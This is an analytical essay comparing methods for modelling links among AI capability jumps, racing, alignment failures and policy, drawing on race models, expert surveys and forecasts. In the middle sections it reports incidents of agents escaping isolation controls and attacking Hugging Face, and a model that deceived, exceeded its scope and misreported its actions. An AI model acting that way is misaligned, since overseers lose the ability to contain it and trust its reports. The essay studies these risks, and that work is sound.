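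In the largest recent survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Experts rated each risk they knew about separately, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

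These answers don't determine the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the correlation would come from overlapping definitions, since an attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count both as a result of dangerous capabilities and as a result of weapons and cyberattacks.

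The survey did ask one kind of conditional question, in which experts rated every risk a second time, assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Comparing the two sets of answers gives something close to one row of a cross-impact matrix, showing the effect of a policy response on each risk. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published averages.

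| Source of catastrophic harm | Chance without new measures | Chance with practical measures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.4 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 0.5 |

The experts thus expected practical measures to cut the odds of catastrophic harm from each source by half or more. However, the survey described the measures in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The figures also concern the harm that racing causes, and don't show whether the measures would reduce racing itself. A policymaker couldn't use them to estimate the effect of a particular law.

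Filling in the rest of the matrix would be hard because 24 risks form 552 ordered pairs. Saeri and colleagues had already avoided splitting the risks more finely because of the burden on their experts. Each expert rated only familiar subjects, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each risk. Fewer would know enough about both risks in a pair to judge the link between them.

Two other recent approaches cover a narrower set of links between risk factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts estimate the values in a risk model at several levels of AI capability. Their estimates show how better AI would change the chance of each step in a cyberattack or the size of the ransom, but not how an attack would affect competition between AI companies or the chance of a new law.

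*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors consider pairs of features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of a particular field. For each pair, they ask whether the combination could open a new route to harm, worsen an existing risk or turn it into a different kind of risk. Some dangers appear only when three or more features combine, but there are too many such combinations to check, so the paper recommends working from a list of known and imagined threats. The pairwise questions are similar to those in a cross-impact study, but they concern the properties of an AI system rather than events such as an AI race or a new law.

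Studying a few major factors would be much easier than filling in a complete matrix of AI risks. The four factors in the running example need only 12 conditional probabilities, so a survey like that of Saeri and colleagues could cover them with an extra page of questions.

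## What is known about the links among capability, alignment, racing and policy

An expert filling in those 12 entries would find some game-theory models of technology races, a few incidents and company decisions from 2026, and a handful of forecasts by people who model AI progress. Hardly any of this evidence is expressed as conditional probabilities, but it suggests a sign for most of the links and shows that several can be either positive or negative.

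### From racing to alignment failure

Safety work takes time, and a developer in a close race has little to spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

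The results also depend on enmity, e, and maximum capability, µ. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level, s, at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also adds x to the chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, every team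 chooses full safety.

The table gives the chance of a disaster according to their formulas, with µ set to 2. The settings are invented.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

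More enmity and more teams, the two settings closest to racing, usually make a disaster more likely, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Doubling the enmity between two teams multiplies the odds of a disaster by 2.4 if they know each other's capabilities, but has no effect if they know nothing. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. Nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill (µ) for real AI companies, so these figures can't go into a matrix.

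The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms observe each other and can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

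If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is *pacing*, in which they slow down enough for safety to keep up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety improves at half the firms' top speed (both numbers are invented). Pacing would then reduce each firm's yearly profit growth by 5 points, so both would prefer pacing to racing if racing carried a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. They could still end up racing at that level of risk, because a firm that slowed down alone would fall behind.

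Information about rivals' progress raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. It lowers the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and so is more tempted to abandon mutual restraint. A law that made companies disclose what their unreleased AI models can do would therefore raise the risk in the first model and lower it in the second. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to an industry in which companies release AI models every few weeks and can adjust to one another.

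Even there, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each firm may suspect that its rival will keep racing whatever happens. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news of a rival's decision can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

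*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and any catastrophe hits everyone. It finds that players race however large the catastrophe is. Models that leave some room for restraint differ from this one on whether holding back changes what rivals do. If it doesn't, a firm that waits gives up the advantage and remains exposed to the catastrophe.

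All of this is theory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and safety a central assumption of its argument and cites earlier writers, including Armstrong and colleagues, in support. Counting the papers that assert the link would therefore overstate the evidence for it. A direct test would compare the safety records of similar developers under more and less competitive pressure, but this would be hard because there are few leading AI companies and they all face strong pressure.

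### From alignment failure to policy

The best evidence about how governments respond to an alignment failure comes from 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that agents under test had got into outside computer systems. In the most prominent case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint centers on this attack, which allegedly involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

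There is good evidence that California's lawsuit against OpenAI was a response to the attack. The state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint is about the attack, and it's hard to see how the state could have brought the same case without it.

The European response is harder to interpret. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. But The Next Web had reported in August that the Commission had just gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers, so it might have used that power on the leading companies within a few months anyway.

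Neither response would count as a binding law in the running example, which requires a new federal statute. California is relying on its existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The attack would not count as a serious alignment failure either. According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage the example requires. An expert using these events to fill in the matrix would have to assume that a far worse incident would lead to legislation, just as a moderate one led to a lawsuit.

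The link from failure to policy is probably positive, but a typical failure may have little effect. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Governments and voters can't respond to incidents they don't know about. The link therefore depends on disclosure, and a matrix could treat public and concealed failures as separate events.

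The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that California's lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". If so, it is hard to tell from the incidents whether racing caused them. Companies could share the problem because competitive pressure leads them all to neglect safety, or because nobody yet knows how to contain such agents.

### How alignment results and policy slow capability

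Sometimes a developer responds to a failure before any government does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. This is unusually direct evidence that a failure can slow capability, since Altman himself gave the breach as the reason.

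A bad test result can be enough to stop a company from releasing a model. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

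This decision withheld a model that OpenAI had already built. Whether that counts as slower progress depends on whether the analyst measures companies' released models or their internal ones. The company also did not stop releasing models in general. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls this pace "breakneck speed".

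Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, before training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the delay. By the company's account, then, it would be a mistake to treat every act of restraint after July as a response to the July attack. The year's incidents could still have influenced Anthropic's view of how much safety was enough.

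Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay adds a median of only 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

This estimate is one of very few published for a single cell in an AI cross-impact matrix, the effect of a policy response on capability. The same model gives much larger effects for a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's latest model to the same proposals.

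| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
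| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A two-week rule thus delays progress far more than a six-week pause, because the rule applies repeatedly as new models arrive. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep to the rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The two sets of figures come from the same family of models, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

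Converting a delay into a change in probability requires one more assumption. Suppose the example's 30% chance of a capability jump is spread evenly over the five years. A delay of 2.5 days would push only the jumps due in the last 2.5 days past the end of 2031, lowering the probability by 0.04 percentage points. A delay of 126 days would lower it by about 2 points. If the jump is likely to come early, even those figures are too high. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Moving that arrival from one month of 2027 to another would not change a five-year probability.

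The delay could still be worthwhile even if its entry is near zero, since its purpose was to gain time for safety work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. That move may do more for safety than the six-week delay, but a matrix of yes-or-no events leaves it out unless the analysts add a factor for safety progress.

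### From capability to racing

People usually assume that a capability jump makes other developers hurry because it brings the prize closer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race, the number of development rounds remaining is a main influence on whether developers behave safely.

But the effect also depends on who makes the jump. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60%. A jump therefore makes the race safer if it comes from the leader and more dangerous if it comes from the runner-up. Similarly, in the stable form of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader may pause and wait.

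The running example defines a jump by an index of AI ability, without saying whose model raised it. The leader may have pulled away or a rival may have caught up, and an expert estimating how a jump would affect racing would have to average over both cases. Treating them as separate events would give each question a clearer answer. A rival catching up seems more relevant at the moment, because Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

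### Racing both blocks and prompts agreements

Competition puts any developer that slows down alone at a disadvantage, which gives rivals a reason to want an agreement. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", a remark Fudenberg and Koh quote in *Racing to Ruin*.

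In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Racing was part of their case for a policy response, since they said "intense competitive pressure" makes it hard for companies and countries to slow down alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But Amodei considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much the United States can do alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over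 China, so international coordination is probably necessary.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Rivalry and that summer's incidents both gave the two governments something to negotiate about, and the reporting channel could be a response to either.

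Whether competition leads to an agreement or prevents one may depend on verification. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Anthropic said that all the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down. Doubts like his are an obstacle, because a company that thinks its rivals are bluffing has little reason to stop.

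### Policy responses with opposite effects

Laws, treaties and companies' own commitments are all policy responses, but they can affect racing in opposite ways. A single entry for "policy" would average these effects and would not accurately describe any of them.

If the leading company alone delays its next model, its rivals can catch up. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1, a fall in the company's lead from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces its safety level from 60% to 30%. The same delay by a company in second place would widen the leader's lead and make the race safer. A treaty that slows every developer equally leaves the lead unchanged, and if it also builds trust, it lowers the enmity and so raises the safety level.

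A delay by one company can still reduce racing if its rivals follow. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that pauses lets the other firm catch up, after which both may pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier change of pace at Anthropic that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions by companies to slow down. Rivals can plan around such pacing but may take a sudden pause as an opportunity.

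Anthropic's six-week delay also shows how one measure can have a large effect on one link and a tiny effect on another. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only days. Both can be right if a company's next release, which customers and rivals see, comes six weeks late while its research hardly slows.

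Laws also vary in how they affect racing. A windfall clause, which commits developers to share very large profits, would make losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the clause using Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which lower enmity means less risk. A strict licensing law could reduce racing by keeping new competitors out, but critics of government intervention worry that it would mainly protect existing companies' profits.

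A cross-impact study should split "policy response" into at least three events: one leading company slows down alone, one government imposes binding limits, and the main rival countries agree on verifiable limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly distinguishes pacing within the United States from pacing internationally, and suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. If domestic rules make a treaty more likely, the matrix also needs an entry for that effect.

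### The weaker links

**Capability to alignment failure.** More capable systems can do more damage when they go wrong, and they may also go wrong more often. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that a model OpenAI shelved did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting its own actions. This is a small piece of evidence, since one pair of models can't establish a trend. Fudenberg and Koh model risk as depending on how far capability is ahead of safety, so a jump in capability would add no risk if safety improved as much at the same time. AI companies hope to achieve this by using AI to speed up safety research, but Lifland doubts that they are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

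**Capability to policy.** In their statement, the employees cite the prospect of automated AI research as their reason for concern, which suggests that fast progress can create demand for policy even without a disaster. But much would still have to happen for a petition to become law, and the same progress may make a government less willing to restrain its own companies.

**Alignment failure to racing.** Altman said after the July breach, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", but OpenAI's run of releases in September suggests that competition soon resumed. The theoretical models don't settle whether an alignment failure slows racing. In most of them a disaster ends the race for everyone, so they cover how the fear of a disaster affects racing, but not how a failure that the industry survives would affect it.

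Racing speeds up the development of AI capabilities almost by definition, and the models include this effect as an assumption. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe the same industry without the competition.

**Policy to alignment failure.** The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected practical measures to roughly halve the odds of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI. The benefit of a pause depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing new technology, so stopping development removes it at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. The July attack is closer to the second case, since it came from agents OpenAI had already built.

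In the table, evidence for a link counts as fair if it comes from documented decisions, weak if it comes mainly from models, forecasts or public statements, and very weak if it is little more than an assumption or a single comparison.

| Link | Likely effect | What could change it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → alignment failure | More likely | Rivals can see and answer each other's moves | Weak |
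| Alignment failure → policy | More likely | The developer keeps the failure secret | Fair |
| Alignment failure → capability | Slower | Only the release stops, while research continues | Fair, but the size is unknown |
| Policy → capability | Slower | The measure affects one training run or every new model | Weak |
| Capability → racing | Either way | The leader or a rival makes the jump | Weak |
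| Racing → policy | Either way | Rivals can verify that the others have slowed down | Weak |
| Policy → racing | Less intense if it binds all rivals | One leading company slows down alone | Weak |
| Capability → alignment failure | More likely | Safety improves as fast as capability | Very weak |
| Capability → policy | More likely | Governments fear losing their lead | Weak |
| Alignment failure → racing | Less intense, perhaps briefly | Companies expect their rivals to continue | Very weak |
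| Racing → capability | Faster | A disaster or a binding limit ends the race | Very weak |
| Policy → alignment failure | Less likely | Models that already exist remain dangerous | Weak |

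## Bayesian networks, fault trees and conditional forecasts compared

Several pairs of factors in that table, such as racing and policy, influence each other. A cross-impact matrix can represent links in both directions, but experts can contradict themselves when they fill it in. Other methods prevent most contradictions by limiting which links analysts can draw or by having experts assess fewer of them.

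### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome and works backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold:

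- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Humans build an AI that can start this process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The fault tree shows which six conditions must occur together, but multiplying their separate probabilities would assume they are independent, so an analyst still has to estimate the probability of each condition given the others.

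Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some safety measures combine. Developers could build safety into the AI before it starts improving itself, or correct its goals during the process. If either measure is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, but if both are necessary, a single failure makes them unsafe. Barrett and Baum drew an "AND/OR?" gate for this and suggested giving each version a probability. If each measure had an independent 30% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of unsafe goals would be 9% if either measure is enough and 51% if both are necessary. Gordon's cross-impact program always multiplies odds, so this question doesn't arise.

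An influence diagram adds decisions to the chance events. Barrett and Baum used one to show where interventions such as research review boards might help. Encouraging safety research has 30 separate arrows in their model because it could affect each kind of safety failure differently. They assigned no numerical probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Readers can therefore use the model to see where a review board might act, but not to estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

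The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped a wider debate in a similar way, from the routes to advanced AI to the ways humans might lose control of it. Its software could accept probabilities, but its 2022 report mainly set out hypotheses and disagreements and did not estimate the overall risk.

In the running example, a fault tree would suit an analysis of how a serious alignment failure could happen, but it would be awkward for exploring what developers and governments would do next, because every branch leads to the failure itself.

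### How a Bayesian network stores a joint distribution

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Every variable has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its direct influences. If the analyst puts the four factors in the order jump (J), racing (R), failure (F) and law (L), the probability of any configuration is a product of four entries:

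P(J, R, F, L) = P(J) × P(R|J) × P(F|J, R) × P(L|J, R, F)

Suppose the chance of a jump is 30%, the chance of racing after a jump is 60%, the chance of a failure given both is 30%, and the chance of a law given all three is 40%. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of a jump, racing and a failure but no law is then 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.40), or about 3.2%.

Answers in this form can't contradict one another. Each answer divides up the futures left by the previous ones, so the probabilities of the 16 configurations always add up to 100%. The experts never state an overall probability for a law, so the calculated one can't conflict with their answers, though it may still surprise them or be wrong.

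| Factor | Direct influences | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | None | 1 |
| Racing | Jump | 2 |
| Alignment failure | Jump, racing | 4 |
| Binding law | Jump, racing, failure | 8 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

These 15 numbers specify the joint distribution of four yes-or-no events. Gordon's matrix requires 16 answers (four initial probabilities and 12 conditional ones) and still relies on an assumption about the effects of combinations. For a problem this small, the network gives more information for slightly less work.

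The advantage disappears as the number of factors grows, because each extra influence on a factor doubles the size of that factor's table. A network of ten fully connected factors needs 1,023 entries, while Gordon's matrix needs 100 answers. Modelers therefore leave out arrows. If at most three factors directly influence any other, ten factors need at most 63 entries.

Each missing arrow, though, assumes that one factor has no direct effect on another. Letting the law depend only on alignment failure would cut the four-factor network from 15 entries to nine. But then, once a failure has happened, racing would make no difference to the chance of a law, which is doubtful if governments fear falling behind.

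Arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, because the multiplication has to start with a variable that depends on no others. To represent feedback, analysts repeat the variables for each period. A failure in 2027 can then make a law in 2028 more likely, and that law can make a failure in 2029 less likely. This doesn't create a loop, because the 2027 and 2029 failures are separate variables.

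If each of the four factors depends on all four in the previous year, each yearly step needs 4 × 16 = 64 entries. The first year needs another 15, so the total is 79 if the same probabilities apply every year, or 271 over five years if they change from year to year.

### A network for AI risk thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks often set a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object to these all-or-nothing limits and propose estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network instead. Its variables would describe AI abilities, attackers and defenses. An arrow might run from an AI model's autonomy to how easily attackers can scale an attack. The final variable could be the level of risk, from low to intolerable.

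The main attraction of a Bayesian network is that analysts can update it with new evidence. They can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. In an invented example, an expert gives phishing messages a 20% chance of getting past a filter, and the analysts count this as two successes in ten cases. If five of the next ten real phishing messages get through, the estimate rises to 7/20, or 35%. Analysts can also work backwards from an observed attack to update the probabilities of its possible causes.

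Jackson and colleagues say such networks can produce meaningful results from scarce data, but acknowledge that there may be too little data to support a complex one. With few real cases, the results mostly reflect the experts' opinions. They propose several validity tests, including whether experts find the model reasonable and whether it covers all the important variables. Only one of their examples compares forecasts with events, by checking whether the model would have predicted a new attack from earlier data. Like the Minuteman demonstration, that test needs safeguards against hindsight.

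The proposal uses phishing as its case study and does not set a definitive threshold. The researchers call the question of when risk becomes intolerable "societal, not statistical".

### Estimating one scenario at a time

Murray and colleagues' approach, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is to build a separate model for each of a few representative scenarios. It has six steps:

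1. Choose scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to them.
5. Ask experts how an AI with a given test result would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for yearly harm.

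The method accounts for some dependence between stages without a large network. Experts estimate each stage's chance of success assuming the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the estimates does not treat the stages as independent.

The simulation also draws all its numbers from one expert at a time. As in the earlier example of pessimists and optimists, this keeps the possibility that one expert is right about everything, which averaging the experts' numbers first would lose.

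The method also does not measure other links, such as the possibility that more attackers try when success is likely. Suppose there is an equal chance of having 10 attackers with a 10% success rate or 50 attackers with a 30% success rate. The expected number of successes is eight, but multiplying the average number of attackers (30) by the average success rate (20%) gives only six.

To test the review process, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all twelve to an expert. The expert objected to all three, which suggests careful reading but doesn't show that the other nine were right. Real damage figures would be a better test. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and yearly records show no change, something in the model is probably wrong.

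The researchers don't claim their method works for diffuse risks, such as labor market disruption, that build up through cascading effects. The links between racing and policy pose the same difficulty, since they don't form a single chain of steps.

### Conditional trees

Another option is to ask which earlier events would most change a forecast about a distant outcome. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*, where the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

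Eight superforecasters rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 selected questions, two of which came from forecasting platforms. Eleven experts concerned about AI answered some of the 13. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. The table shows how many times as likely each group thought extinction would be if an event happened.

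| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other essentials by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, experts or developers conclude by 2030 that a top lab's AI was deceptive | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 after it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 1.3 | 4.2 |
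| The US and China compete closely in AI, or many companies do, by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The figure of 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who said the event would raise the chance of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The average for the other seven was about 1.

The surprisingly low figures for competition don't show that racing is harmless. Both groups already gave such competition nearly a 40% chance, so their overall forecasts included much of its effect. The question also combined a race between countries with one between companies, and only four experts answered it.

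The survey software asked respondents to revise any conditional probability that exceeded its mathematical upper limit. In a later survey, seven superforecasters gave the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of four events, and the chance of extinction if that combination happened. Since the 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, the answers formed a complete joint distribution of the four events and extinction.

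The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction was now 0.94%. Two of them had raised their estimates since the first survey, either because of events in the meantime or because of the exercise itself. If all four events happened, the average estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%.

Multiplying the separate effects from the earlier surveys, as Gordon's program would, gives a chance above 90%. The comparison is rough because the hundredfold answer inflates one of the effects and the surveys averaged answers differently. But it still shows how far multiplication can overshoot when several events are signs of the same danger.

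McCaslin and colleagues found that the interview questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. They measured informativeness by how much the superforecasters expected the answers to change their minds, so the result doesn't show that those changes would make their forecasts more accurate. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently, which may also limit what such questions can reveal about disagreements.

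### Only one branch can be scored

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a forecasting platform, pairs the extinction question with each of four indicator events. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome if an event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious alignment failure at 8% if a law passes and 12% if it doesn't. If the law passes, later events can help test the 8% estimate, but nobody will see what would have happened without the law. The four-point difference, which matters most to a policymaker, therefore remains untested.

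The same limit applies to the other methods. The Bayesian network has eight entries for a law, one for each combination of the other three factors, and only the entry for the combination that occurs can be tested. Forecasters therefore need many similar questions to build a track record on conditional probabilities.

Even a perfect track record would not show that the forecasts measured causal effects. In an invented example, two situations are equally likely. Either AI is dangerous and the public is alarmed, or AI is safer and few people worry. Any law comes before a failure.

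| | AI is dangerous | AI is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a failure with a law | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a failure without a law | 40% | 4% |

The law halves the risk in both cases. But most laws pass when AI is dangerous, so the correct conditional forecasts are an 18% chance of a failure with a law and 11% without one. A policymaker who mistook the difference for the law's effect would conclude that the law was harmful.

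A Bayesian network that included the level of danger could give the right answer. If the analyst kept the chance of each level of danger at 50% whether or not the law passed, the chance of a failure would be 11% with the law and 22% without it. This works only if the analyst knows which common causes to include. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal or ask whether they were.

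The distinction matters for projects that use forecasts to choose policies. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, for example, brought together forecasters and subject experts to consider four possible states of the world in 2030 and look for the policies that would most reduce AI risk.

### The methods side by side

The counts below are for the four yes-or-no factors.

| Method | What experts provide | Number of answers | Always coherent? | Loops allowed? | What events can test |
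|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-impact matrix | Initial and conditional probabilities | 16 | No | Yes, but each event is decided once | Final probabilities |
| Cross-impact balances | Influence scores | 24, if opposite states mirror each other | Does not apply | Yes | Very little, without probabilities |
| Fault tree | Chances of basic events and how they combine | Depends on the detail | Yes, if the analyst handles shared causes correctly | No | Chance of the final event |
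| Bayesian network | Tables of conditional probabilities | Up to 15 | Yes | Only across time periods | Any event's probability |
| Scenario-based estimation | Frequency, chance of success and damage | Depends on the detail | Yes | No | Yearly harm |
| Conditional tree | Chances of earlier events and of one outcome given each | 7, or 15 for every combination | Only with every combination | No | The branch that occurs |

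The experts at the 2026 workshop did not agree on which structure suits which AI risk. Jackson and colleagues report that they increasingly expected the field to need several models. A model that shows whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would help most. Two models can also be useful together if they give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order.

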